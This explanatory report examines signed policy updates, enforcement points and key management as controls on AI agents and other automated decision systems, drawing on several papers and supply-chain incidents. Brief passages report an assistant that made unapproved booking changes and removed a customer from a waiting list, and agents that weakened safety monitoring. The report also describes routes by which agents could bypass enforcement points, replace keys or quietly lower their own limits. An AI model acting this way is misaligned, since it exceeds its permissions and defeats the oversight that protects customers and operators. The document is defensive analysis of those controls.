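# Signed policy updates and expiring emergency overrides as controls on automated decision systems

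## How automated decision systems get their rules, and who can change them

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions without a person approving each one. Banks use such systems to release or hold payments, hospitals use them to sort patients by urgency, and network operators use them to filter traffic. Companies now also run AI agents this way, giving a language model a task and letting it choose the steps and work through other software. Some decision systems contain AI, while others are a few hundred lines of ordinary code. All of them follow rules that sometimes need to change, for example when a new kind of fraud appears, or when a supplier fails and staff need the system to do something for a week that it normally blocks.

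Whoever can change an automated decision system's rules controls the system. Designers can limit that power with signed policy updates and expiring emergency overrides. With signed updates, the system accepts new rules only if authorised people have signed them with cryptographic keys. With expiring overrides, a rule made for an emergency lapses at a set time unless those people renew it.

### The parts of a decision system

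In an automated decision system, the decider is the model or program that proposes an action. The policy is the set of machine-readable rules for what the system may do, must refuse or must pass to a person. The enforcement point is a component outside the decider that checks each proposed action against the policy before the action takes effect.

Many systems have no such separation. Their operators write the rules into the prompt, the text instructions that a language model receives along with its task. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot stop it if the model proposes it. Checks inside the agent's own code are little better when the agent can write code, because that code can bypass them. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls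 the checking component and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where every action must go through the check before it reaches the outside world.

A case from August 2026 shows why the difference matters. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. Evidently nothing outside the assistant's reach was enforcing the gym's time limit.

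Official advice has moved the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote, recommends central policy decision points for each action, constraints that agents cannot override, and a ban on agents modifying their own privileges. Checking each action matters because, if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker who later takes over a component can keep using the stale approval.

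Even an external check works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that can run arbitrary code may find a way to call the payment service or the database directly, in which case the enforcement point never receives the action. Kaptein and colleagues assume that the surrounding architecture closes these routes, and they list whether it closes all of them as an open problem.

### A payments agent

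An agent that makes payments for a bank's customers may, for example, send up to 2,000 on its own when the payment's risk score is below 0.70. It must pass any other payment to a person. A separate fraud model produces the risk score, which is a number between 0 and 1. The enforcement point sits between the agent and the bank's payment service, and it alone holds the credentials for that service.

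This example is a shortened version of one in *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), which proposes a file format for agents' rules. In the full version, the agent may pay without asking only if the payment is within the limits on amount and risk, the customer has passed identity checks and has paid this payee before, the device is reasonably trusted, and there is no sanctions match. The agent must send the payment to a supervisor if the risk score is 0.70 or more, or if the payment is 1,000 or more to a new payee. It must refuse the payment if there is a sanctions match or the customer has failed an identity check. For example, if the other conditions are met, a payment of 1,500 to a familiar payee goes through at a risk score of 0.40 but goes to a supervisor at 0.75.

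The three rules that Mavračić prints do not cover a payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee at 0.40, or one of 300 to a new payee. He presents the rules as a selection, so the full file may cover both cases, but every enforcement point needs a default for actions that match no rule. In the simplified version, the default is to refer the action to a person. That default is as much a part of the policy as the 2,000 figure, and someone who could switch it to "allow" could let unmatched actions through without changing anything else.

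### Hashes, keys and signatures

An intruder, or the agent itself, could change 2,000 to 20,000 in the policy file, so the enforcement point needs a way to detect the edit.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files that share one. Mavračić has the bank store the hash of each approved policy in a registry, so that a changed file no longer matches its entry. This reveals tampering as long as the intruder cannot change the registry too. Anyone can compute a hash, so a matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not who approved them.

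A digital signature supplies that. The standard account is NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each signer has two linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. For the payments agent the procedure runs like this:

1. The signer's software computes the hash of the finished policy file.
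2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which travels with the file.
3. The enforcement point receives both, computes the file's hash afresh, and runs a test that takes the hash, the signature and the public key. The test succeeds only if the file is unaltered and the signature came from the matching private key.
4. If the test succeeds, the new policy can take force. If it fails, the enforcement point rejects the file and keeps the policy it has.

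When the intruder changes the figure to 20,000, the file's hash changes too, so the old signature no longer matches. The intruder cannot make a new signature without the private key. One of the approved methods signs the whole file instead of its hash, with the same result.

This depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone with a copy can sign as its owner. The public key can be read by anyone, but the enforcement point must hold the right one. An intruder who replaces it with their own public key can sign any rules they like, and the enforcement point will accept them. NIST adds that following the standard does not make a particular product secure.

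Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Governable AI* that eight billion people, each contributing a 128-core processor, would need roughly 6 × 10⁴⁷ years to guess a 256-bit key. They conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than guess, as long as the mathematical assumptions behind the system hold. A signature's protection against forgery depends mainly on those assumptions. Anyone can see the public key, and only the difficulty of a mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, keeps them from deriving the private key from it. A faster way to solve that problem would make the guessing time irrelevant.

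Such methods are a current concern. NIST warned in its 2023 standard that the algorithms it specified are not expected to withstand a large quantum computer. In December 2026, after AI companies had made new discoveries in cryptography, the agency said it would retire quantum-vulnerable algorithms sooner than planned, though it gave no dates. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains that once an algorithm is broken, forged credentials pass the signature check. The same applies to forged policies. US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Even so, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to inventory their signatures and make quantum-resistant signatures for firmware (the software built into a device)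 an early priority, since some hardware cannot switch algorithms after purchase. An enforcement point that can check only one kind of signature has the same weakness.

### What a signature covers

A signature protects the files that went into it and no others. At least six things can alter which payments leave the bank:

- the policy text, such as the rule that certain payments go to a person;
- the thresholds, 2,000 and 0.70, which may sit in the policy file or in a separate settings file;
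- reference data, such as the sanctions list and the record of familiar payees;
- the prompts that the agent receives;
- the weights of the models, meaning the numbers that training produced, both in the agent and in the fraud model that computes the risk score;
- the code of the enforcement point, along with the public keys stored there.

Suppose the bank signs only the policy file, including its thresholds. Someone retrains the fraud model, maliciously or by accident, so that nearly every payment scores 0.50. The threshold in the file is still 0.70 and the signature still verifies, but the risk rule now catches almost nothing. Similarly, someone could delete a name from the sanctions list without invalidating the signature.

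Changes to the agent's own prompts and weights are less dangerous here, because they affect what the agent proposes but not the limits on which proposals get through. A manipulated agent can still do harm by repeatedly sending 1,900 to a familiar payee, with each payment within the rules, unless the policy also limits how often it may pay.

Designs differ in what must be signed or registered. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compute a hash over an agent's mandate, prohibitions and upper limit of authority, and require the operator's signature for any change that would widen that authority. They leave out weights, memory, skills and tool versions so that the agent can keep learning without a new signature each time. Kaptein and colleagues record a hash of the agent's definition, so that a revised prompt or an added tool shows up at the start of the next task and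 requires a new registration. In Wang and colleagues' design, authorised people sign both the rules and the software module that enforces them, using separate terminals that stay offline and switched off between signings.

If the bank signs everything, every retraining of the fraud model waits for a signer, and signers who approve files all day may stop reading them. If it signs only the policy, it has to protect the other five routes in some other way.

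Different people usually control different items on the list, which affects who can change the rules. At the bank, compliance staff may write the policy while engineers maintain the enforcement point and a vendor supplies the fraud model. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) distinguish the power to update a policy from the powers to update firmware, replace keys, override a decision or switch a component off. They ask which combinations of parties could use any of these powers to bring about a given action. On their analysis, a second component adds no separation if one party can change its rule, produce all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it.

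This test is hard for the bank to pass. If a single administrator runs the agent's server and can also restart the enforcement point with its checks off, the signature stops outsiders but not the administrator. Wu and colleagues applied the method to a model of a protocol from the security company they work for. The ordinary route to an action needed five separately controlled parts of the system, while a route that began by replacing a certificate, the file that ties a public key to its owner, needed three.

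### Two claims

The first claim is that signing prevents outsiders and the system itself from changing the rules. The idea comes from software updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how consumer devices typically accept new firmware only if it carries a signature made with the manufacturer's private key. The same check works for a policy, since a policy is also a file. But policy changes can be more urgent, since a bank under attack may need a new threshold within the hour.

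Wang and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim, arguing that even an AI that knows every detail of the system and is trying to cause a catastrophe could not alter or evade the signed rules. Their argument depends on substantial conditions: the AI runs on a separate device from the machinery it directs, nobody attacks the hardware, people can write adequate safety rules, the keys do not leak and the cryptography holds. Qin and colleagues make the narrower claim that only an operator-signed update can widen what the agent may do, while the agent can tighten its own limits without asking. Both versions restrict everyone except the authorised signers, who can change the rules as they please.

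The second claim is that expiry stops emergency rules from becoming permanent. Suppose the bank's fraud model goes down and the bank signs an override that lets the agent send up to 500 without a risk score for the next 24 hours. After 24 hours, the enforcement point stops applying the override and returns to the base policy, which applies when there is no emergency. To extend the exception, the bank must sign a new override.

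Expiring emergency overrides have two older sources. Hospitals have break-glass access, named after the pane over a fire alarm, which lets a clinician open a normally restricted patient record in an emergency and logs the access for later review. Legislatures have sunset clauses, which give a law an end date so that its powers lapse unless legislators vote to renew them. Break-glass access usually concerns one person and one patient, whereas an override changes what a machine does in every case until it expires. Software has an advantage over sunset clauses, because a lapsed law ends in practice only if officials and courts treat it as ended, while an enforcement point with a correct clock stops applying the rule automatically.

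*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how states might jointly set rules that hardware enforces, proposes signed rule updates that expire after, for example, three months. The expiry is meant to keep every user on the latest rules, not to end emergency powers. All the approving states would have to sign a new set of rules, but a majority could extend the current one. That may suit ordinary rules, where a lapse would be disruptive, but it would make an emergency rule easier to keep than to adopt.

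## What a signature on a policy proves, and what it leaves open

A valid signature on a policy file proves that a person or machine used a particular private key to sign exactly that file. It does not prove that anyone read the file or that the decision system follows the rules in it. Showing that signing stops a system from changing its own rules therefore requires much more than a valid signature, and most of those additional requirements are not cryptographic.

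### A signed update from start to finish

*Governable AI* (Wang et al.) sets out a ten-step procedure for updating rules. Suppose the bank wants to lower the payments agent's limit from 2,000 to 1,500. A compliance officer takes the new policy file to the offline signing terminal.

1. The officer plugs in a USB key whose chip holds the private key.
2. The officer starts the signing program and asks it to sign the file.
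3. The program computes the file's hash.
4. The program sends the hash to the chip.
5. The chip signs the hash with the private key.
6. The program collects the signature from the chip.
7. The officer copies the file and the signature to the enforcement point.
8. The enforcement point computes the hash of the file it has received.
9. It applies its stored public key to the signature, which gives back the hash that the chip signed.
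10. It compares the two hashes and loads the new policy if they match.

At step 9, some signature algorithms return a yes or no instead of the original hash, which has the same effect. The enforcement point also checks the file's version number to guard against old policies. Later sections cover this defence.

The chip never releases the private key. Step 7 can use any route, even a network that an attacker controls, because any change to the file on the way makes the hashes differ at step 10. The weak point is earlier, in the signing program, because the chip receives only a hash and has no access to the policy behind it. A tampered signing program could show the officer a limit of 1,500 while sending the chip the hash of a file with a limit of 15,000, and the signature would be valid. Wang and colleagues propose running the signing program on a machine with a security chip that checks each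 piece of software before it loads and blocks anything altered.

Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes a working system that does much the same for many files at once. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that makes decisions for other software, such as whether a user may open a record. It downloads its rules in archives called bundles, every 10 to 20 seconds in the documentation's example, and applies them without a restart. A signed bundle contains an extra file that lists every other file with its hash, and the signature covers that list. The bank could therefore put the policy text, the thresholds and the sanctions list into one bundle and protect them with one signature.

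When a signed bundle arrives, the program makes three checks. It verifies the signature on the list with a public key the operators supplied separately. It confirms that the list and the bundle contain exactly the same files, so nobody can add an extra one. Then it recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the list. If any check fails, the program keeps its existing bundle and reports the failure in its status output and error log. This is a sensible default, but if the bank's new bundle fails a check, the agent keeps paying up to 2,000 while the compliance officer believes the limit is 1,500, until somebody reads the log.

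The signed list can include the time of signing and the name of the issuer, but the program ignores both when it verifies. It allows only one signature per bundle, so a bank that wants two officers to approve a change must arrange that elsewhere or write its own extension. The permitted hash functions include MD5 and SHA-1, which a bank should rule out because researchers have constructed different files with the same hash under each.

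### The argument in five premises

With the procedure in view, the argument that a system cannot loosen its own rules looks like this:

1. Every consequential action passes through the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point loads only signed policy.
3. The system cannot use a signing key, and cannot get a person or another machine to sign for it.
4. The system cannot alter the checking code or the public key stored with it.
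5. The signed policy covers the behaviour that matters.

Therefore the system cannot loosen the limits on what it does.

The reasoning is sound. A system could gain more freedom only by bypassing the check, getting unsigned rules loaded, obtaining a signature, changing the check, or finding something harmful that the policy permits, and each premise rules out one of these. But all five premises have to hold at once, and cryptography helps with only the second and third. The other three depend on how engineers have laid out the network, who has administrator rights, and how well the rules are written.

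### Actions that go round the check

Only the enforcement point holds the credentials for the payment service, so the payment rules cover payments the agent makes itself. But if the agent can also send email, it can ask a clerk to release 9,000. No payment rule applies to that message because it is not a payment, and a busy clerk may comply. The same is true of a request to another agent that has its own payment credentials.

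Agents that write code are even harder to control. Even when their code does not bypass the check, the enforcement point may receive only a single request to run a script, and everything the script does is then covered by that one approval. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running code in a closed environment that submits each operation for approval separately, but they say that connecting such an environment to the policy engine still requires engineering work.

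The paper's reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company with which all three authors are affiliated. In it, agents call the policy engine before each step. By the paper's own distinction, this is voluntary compliance unless something outside the agent makes the call unavoidable.

The premise can also fail temporarily, when the enforcement point crashes. The bank must then either stop all the agent's payments or let them through unchecked, which leaves the signed policy unenforced during the outage. Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping the payments wherever regulation requires guarantees.

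### Unsigned rules

Open Policy Agent verifies the signatures on policy bundles only if its operators have configured it to. It rejects unsigned bundles when a key is configured. If no key is configured, it rejects signed bundles but activates unsigned ones without any check. Its commands meant for testing do not verify signatures.

So whether the second premise is true depends on a single setting outside the signed bundle. Operators can also limit a bundle to part of the program's data and load the rest through another interface. By default, that interface cannot overwrite the bundle's data, but the signature does not cover data loaded through it. If the bank signs its rules but loads its list of familiar payees separately, anyone who can write to that list can change which payments need a supervisor.

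### Getting a signature without the key

A chip that never releases its key prevents copying. It does nothing about a process that signs whatever it receives. (Stolen keys and misled signers belong to the next section.)

Many organisations keep their policies in a code repository, a shared store that records every change, and use an automated pipeline to build and publish them. If the bank's pipeline also signs the policy, anyone with permission to change the main branch can get a policy signed without holding the private key. An agent assigned to tidy the repository may well have that permission. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with their offline terminal, but it requires a person for every update.

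The best evidence on what a signature proves comes from software packages, which are collections of reusable code that developers download, often automatically, from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package can carry a provenance record, a signed statement of the repository, code change and automated build that produced it. In 2026 attackers repeatedly distributed malicious packages through the publishers' legitimate channels, and the provenance records did not always help.

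AsyncAPI, a widely used set of npm packages, is the clearest case. Microsoft reported that on 14 July 2026 attackers published five malicious versions of four packages within about ninety minutes. All five carried valid provenance records, which accurately named the repositories, changes and build processes, but nobody at the project had authorised those changes. The attackers could act as the project's automation account. Once they submitted changes under its name, the normal release process built and published the packages with their provenance records, so the attackers did not need to break into the registry.

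Microsoft could not determine how the attackers obtained the account's credentials. But it found that someone had demonstrated a weakness in one of the project's automated workflows in April, and that a fix proposed in May was still under review when the attack happened.

Something similar had already happened to a set of Red Hat packages. SecuriTricks' *Preinstall to persistence* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's research, reports 32 malicious packages across more than 90 versions. These also went out through legitimate build processes and carried authentic provenance signatures.

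Attackers used a different method against Microsoft's durabletask package, uploading three malicious versions within 35 minutes on 19 May. Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, found no build run behind any of them and concluded that the attackers had used the package's real publishing credentials to upload directly to PyPI. The malicious versions therefore could not have had a genuine provenance record from the project's build, and a developer who required one would have been safe from them. That developer would probably have had to refuse the genuine versions too, because the project published them with an ordinary access token and did not use the registry's system for tying uploads to a build.

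The evidence is less complete for Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious versions published on 17 November. The attacker uploaded the second after the registry had quarantined the first, so the quarantine had not cut off publishing access. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) points to a maintainer account created the same day. According to an opinion article, Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?*, Microsoft said the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the source repository.

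None of this shows whether the two versions carried valid provenance records. If they did, either the records pointed somewhere other than Microsoft's clean source, or someone had interfered with the build. Microsoft closed the repository until 30 November. Taylor apologised for the disruption and called the closure a necessary precaution in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (2026).

In June, attackers again used the contributor account from the durabletask attack, this time to put a malicious change into that project's repository without publishing a package. Kurmi (2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts the code, then disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. The change added configuration files that ran a credential-stealing program when a developer opened the project in any of four coding tools. One of the files was a rule for an AI coding agent. The tools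 apparently loaded these files because they were in the project folder, without checking who had approved them. Provenance records for packages do not cover such files. The second premise failed here because the rules that reached the AI agent needed no signature.

After the May attacks, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, advised people to stop treating verified-publisher and attestation badges as signs that a package is safe to install. That is good advice, but investigators can still use an accurate record to find the change that did the damage. The same problem arose in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, when, according to Eurasia Review, customers received compromised updates from the vendor's own website with the vendor's digital signature.

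This only partly applies to policies. A malicious package can run its own code on the machine that installs it, whereas a bad policy can only permit what the agent was already able to propose. A policy also has a few known signers, and a page of rules is easier to read than a software release. These advantages disappear if nobody reads the page. A bank has the same weakness as AsyncAPI if its pipeline signs policies automatically, but it can mostly avoid this by signing them on an offline terminal.

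The Eurasia Review article proposes separating the authority to deliver an update from the authority to set limits on what the software can do. The vendor may deliver updates, but the customer sets the limits, enforces them outside the software where possible, and does not let a valid update widen them. For the bank, this means the vendor can sign a new fraud model but not a new payment limit. Because more approvals can delay urgent security fixes, the article recommends letting routine maintenance through under limits approved in advance and requiring separate approval only for changes that widen the software's authority. That seems right, although someone still has to decide which changes those are, and the vendor's description of its own update is a poor basis for deciding.

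### Changing the checker

The checking code and the public key are files on a machine that somebody administers. In Open Policy Agent's example, the public key is in the same configuration file as the download address and the polling interval. Operations staff have ordinary reasons to edit such a file. If the bank lets an agent edit it, say, to adjust the polling interval, the agent can also replace the key.

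OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. This is relevant to the fourth premise, that a system cannot alter the mechanisms that check it.

Wang and colleagues tested their protection for the enforcement program and its rule file on a Linux prototype. The operating system refused to run the program or open the rule file once either had been altered. It also blocked a separate program, simulating a malicious AI tool, that tried to reach the equipment directly. They say it would block any such program, even one with full administrator rights.

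These are standard Linux features working as intended, and the results are unsurprising. But a signature check happens when software loads. An operating system with an undiscovered flaw can still have a valid signature, and an attacker who exploits the flaw while the system is running never has to alter a signed file. Wang and colleagues need to address this problem because they assume an adversary that can identify every vulnerability. They argue that the enforcement program is simple enough for engineers to verify completely, which is plausible for a small rule checker but much less plausible for all of Linux underneath it. An administrator who can install the access restriction can also usually remove it, so an agent that obtains administrator rights is a greater danger than the test suggests.

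### Rules that miss the behaviour

The fifth premise is the hardest to secure, because it can fail while every check succeeds.

For example, the fraud model might normally score a payment of 1,900 at 0.82 because the payee's account appears in recent fraud reports, which the model reads from a database. If the import of new reports fails overnight and leaves the table empty, the model scores the payment at 0.35 instead. The policy's signature still verifies, and the enforcement point correctly finds that the amount and score are below the policy's limits of 2,000 and 0.70, so the payment goes out.

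Suppose an agent keeps notes on payees, and a fraud model treats a note such as "confirmed by the customer" as evidence of low risk. The agent can lower a risk score by writing such a note, perhaps in good faith. In practice, this loosens the agent's own limit without changing a rule, a key or the enforcement point.

Signing the data helps only partly. A sanctions list changes slowly enough for a person to approve each version, but a risk score is new for every payment. The fraud model's server could sign scores automatically, but this would prove only where a score came from, not that the score was right. Rules about the data would give better protection. The bank could refer every payment to a person when the fraud reports are more than a day old, and bar the agent from writing to anything the fraud model reads.

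Rules that check one action at a time also fail to account for how actions combine. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent may read a confidential database and then send an outside email, where each step is permitted but the two together leak data. In the fuller policy from *Policy Cards*, a payee counts as familiar once the customer has paid them. A supervisor who approves a payment of 5 to a new payee is probably thinking only about that payment, but the approval also changes how the policy treats the next payment of 900, which may need no approval.

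To catch such sequences, Kaptein and colleagues let each policy take into account everything the agent has done so far in the task. Each policy returns a number p between 0 and 1, the probability that the next action would violate it. The engine combines the n policies into one score, which treats them as independent:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The engine then allows the action, pauses it (for human approval, for example) or blocks it, depending on thresholds that the organisation sets separately from the policies. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the whole system more permissive without changing any policy file, so a bank that signs its policies needs to sign the thresholds with them.

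One of these policies checks whether the agent's definition has changed since it was registered. When the organisation registers an agent, the engine stores a hash of the agent's definition, including its prompts and tools. At the start of each task, the engine hashes the running definition and compares the two hashes. The policy returns 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A result of 1 makes one factor in the formula zero, so the total score is 1 whatever the other policies return, and the engine rejects the agent before it takes a step.

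This check is easy to run and catches an agent that has rewritten its own prompt since the last task. It does not catch one that does so during a task, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks run to thousands of steps. Repeating the check before sensitive actions would narrow that gap. The check also relies on the stored hash, so anyone who can write to the register can approve a changed agent. Even with an unchanged definition, an agent can behave differently, for instance because it has accumulated new memories or because a vendor has updated the model without changing its name. The paper cites Rath (2026) on groups of agents whose behaviour drifted over long interactions, through steps that each looked tolerable.

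### What the proof in *Governable AI* covers

Wang and colleagues offer a formal proof, based on five premises, that an AI cannot break their system. The proof assumes, without establishing, that the AI and the equipment it directs are on separate devices, that the rules are adequate, and that there are no physical attacks. The paper's example of such an attack is a robot that solders the equipment's control circuits to the AI's output. The rules need only cover foreseeable dangers, since signers can update them.

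The proof also idealises the cryptography. For example, it assumes that two different files can't have the same hash, when such a pair is possible but infeasible to construct.

The central object is a function, rectify(c, r, s). It takes a command c from the AI, a set of rules r and the current state s of the equipment, and it returns the command that the enforcement point passes on. The result may be the original command, a safer substitute or no action at all. The assumption about good rules then becomes a formula. There is some rule set q such that, for every command c and every state s,

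rectify(c, q, s) is in Acceptable(s),

where Acceptable(s) is the set of commands that are safe in state s.

The proof has nine steps. If a signature made for one file verifies for another, the two files must be the same and the keys must match. Applying this to the enforcement program shows that the running program is the one the developers signed, and applying it to the rules shows that the loaded rules are q. So the genuine program is applying the genuine rules, and by the assumption about q, every command it passes on is acceptable.

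The cryptography shows that the right program has loaded the right rules, which supports the second premise. The fifth premise is assumed, and the conclusion restates it. If the officer had signed a limit of 20,000 by mistake, every step about signatures would still hold, and the system would enforce 20,000. Wang and colleagues state that the completeness of the rules is outside their paper's scope.

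The paper supports the first, third and fourth premises less formally. Its formulas include no route from the AI to the equipment that bypasses the enforcement point, so they cannot prove that such a route is blocked. The paper argues separately that the operating system blocks it, that the security chip protects the operating system, and that the private key cannot leave its own chip. These engineering arguments are reasonable, but they are not part of the proof, and they assume no physical attacks. A bank that runs its agent and its enforcement point on one server does not satisfy the assumption about separate devices.

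The formula also assumes that the sensor readings are correct, because it uses s both for the state that the enforcement point reads and for the state that determines whether a command is safe. Wang and colleagues bar the AI from the sensors, but their list of six attack surfaces covers only the rules, the software, the security platform and the signing key. It omits false readings from any other cause.

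Their route-planning experiment has the same feature. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned routes across grid maps, with and without an enforcement point that rejected moves off the road and prompted the model to try again. Without it, the model succeeded in 90% of attempts on maps of 3 by 3 squares, 70% on 5 by 5 and 10% on 7 by 7. With it, the model succeeded every time. The enforcement point had the true map, and staying on the road was the only rule that mattered. The bank's enforcement point has a risk score instead, which is another model's estimate, and the proof is no evidence that the estimate is accurate.

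## Who holds the keys, and how key management fails

Suppose one compliance officer holds the only key that can sign the policy for a bank's payments agent. A thief who copies the key can rewrite the agent's rules, and if the officer loses the key, nobody can change them. Key management is mostly an attempt to reduce one of these risks without increasing the other.

### How many signatures to require

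With threshold signing, the bank gives keys to n signers, and the enforcement point accepts a policy only if at least m of them have signed it. Wang and colleagues offer this as an option in their design and compare it to a parliament voting by majority. The simplest version needs no new cryptography. The policy file carries a list of ordinary signatures, and the enforcement point counts how many different signers provided a valid one.

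Suppose a thief has a 0.05 chance of obtaining any given key in a year, and the thefts are independent, so that losing one key makes losing another no more likely. The chance that the thief gets at least m of n keys is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n,

where p is 0.05 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. For a 3-of-5 rule this gives

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

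If each of five keys independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, and any one of them is enough to sign an update, the chance that a thief can sign one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. That is higher than the 0.05 chance with a single key, because stealing any of the five is enough.

The same formula applies to absent signers. If each signer has a 5% chance of being unreachable when the bank needs a signature, a 5-of-5 rule blocks the update about 23% of the time.

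| Signatures required, out of 5 | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the bank cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.23 |

The 3-of-5 rule balances the two risks only because both probabilities are 0.05 in this example. The harms also differ, since a forged policy may empty customers' accounts, while a blocked update usually means waiting a day, which is tolerable unless the bank is under attack. The 0.05 is also invented, and Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that the probability of a key's compromise is difficult to determine. The calculations are useful for comparing rules but make poor forecasts.

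### Keys that fail together

The weakest part of this arithmetic is the assumption that keys are compromised independently. Suppose three people hold the five keys, two of them holding two each, and a thief has a 0.05 chance of compromising each person. Any two people hold at least three keys between them, so the chance of defeating the 3-of-5 rule rises to about 0.007, six times the earlier figure. If all five keys are on one server, the chance is 0.05, the same as for a single key. Samuel and colleagues warn that small organisations are likely to keep their keys this way, because people who have too many keys to look after store them together.

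Shared software is harder to notice. Suppose each key still has a 0.05 chance of theft, but 0.01 of that comes from a flaw that would expose all five keys at once, because every signer uses the same signing program. The 3-of-5 rule then fails with probability 0.011. Requiring all five signatures lowers that only to about 0.01, compared with 0.0000003 when the thefts were independent. Faulty key-generation software has repeatedly produced guessable keys, which is why Samuel and colleagues recommend using different kinds of key and different software to generate them.

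Absences cluster too. An outage that makes the bank want an emergency rule may also stop its signers from logging in.

### Signers who could not see what they signed

In February 2025, thieves took about 401,000 ether, then worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a multi-signature wallet, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that moves funds only when enough of its owners have signed.

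The thieves did not need to steal the owners' keys. Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms Bybit hired to investigate, found that the attackers had planted code in the web interface of Safe, the wallet provider whose site the owners used to review transactions. Two days after the attackers planted the code, the owners went to approve a routine transfer. The site displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. When they signed it, it replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. The code targeted Bybit's wallet, so Safe's other customers had little chance of noticing it, and the attackers removed it within minutes of the theft.

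The signature threshold did not help because all the signers relied on the same web page. Samuel and colleagues treat an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to one who has the key, and the wallet also had no way to distinguish the two.

A bank that signs policies is in a better position than Bybit was. The bank can withdraw a bad policy, though not the payments already made under it. Nobody can recall a blockchain transfer. Signers can also read a policy, whereas most people can make little sense of a raw transaction on a signing device's small screen. But few signers will work out from reading a long policy how it would affect the next day's payments.

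One remedy is to show signers which decisions would change. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a checking layer for companies' AI agents in which engineers run a fixed set of cases through a proposed policy before it goes live. This produces a "decision diff", a list of the cases that the policy would newly allow, refuse or send to a person. Suppose the officer means to lower the payments agent's limit from 2,000 to 1,500, but the file contains 15,000. A diff based on last month's payments should show some payments between 1,500 and 2,000 newly going to a supervisor. Instead, it would show payments of 9,000 newly allowed, which the officer can spot without reading any policy code.

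Giving signers a list of the past decisions an update would change seems clearly worth doing, though Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested how well their engine decides cases, not how many bad updates signers would catch with such a list. A new rule that allows any payment to one particular account changes no past decision if nobody has ever paid that account, so signers also need to see the changed text and test cases written for each changed rule. The list could also be false, because if a tampered program both feeds the signing device and produces the list, it can show the effects of a harmless file. Each signer should therefore run the comparison on a separate machine and check that the hash of the tested file matches the hash on the signing device.

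Software can mislead signers even when there is no attacker. Ripple's *Manage policies*, the documentation for a product that institutions use to hold digital assets, describes how the web form can alter a policy created through the programming interface when someone edits it. If the policy listed no types of operation, the form adds every type it offers. If the policy applied to requests from an automated service, the form makes it apply to requests from people instead. Someone who meant only to correct a description could therefore change which operations the policy covers and whose requests it applies to. Ripple advises users to check the full contents on the final screen.

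### Separate keys for separate jobs

A threshold makes it harder to obtain a signature. Separating roles limits what a signature is good for. Samuel and colleagues built The Update Framework, a system for distributing software updates securely, around four roles:

- The root role signs a list of the keys and thresholds for every role, including its own.
- The targets role signs a list of the approved files and their hashes.
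- The release role signs a list of the current versions of those lists, so that nobody can combine files from different dates.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived pointer to the newest release list, and signs it again at frequent intervals.

Samuel and colleagues define a key's risk as the chance that it is compromised multiplied by the damage that would result. The timestamp key has to sign constantly, so it sits on a networked machine, where it is most likely to be stolen. They therefore gave it so little power that a thief who has only that key can hide new updates for a while but cannot get anything malicious installed. Compromised root keys would do the most damage, so their holders keep them offline and seldom use them.

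To install malicious software without the root keys, an attacker needs enough targets keys and also the release and timestamp keys. Many projects would automate the release and timestamp signatures, which weakens this protection because an attacker who breaks into the signing machine then needs only the targets keys. The paper recommends thresholds for the root and targets roles, even if only 2-of-2, and a single key each for the release and timestamp roles.

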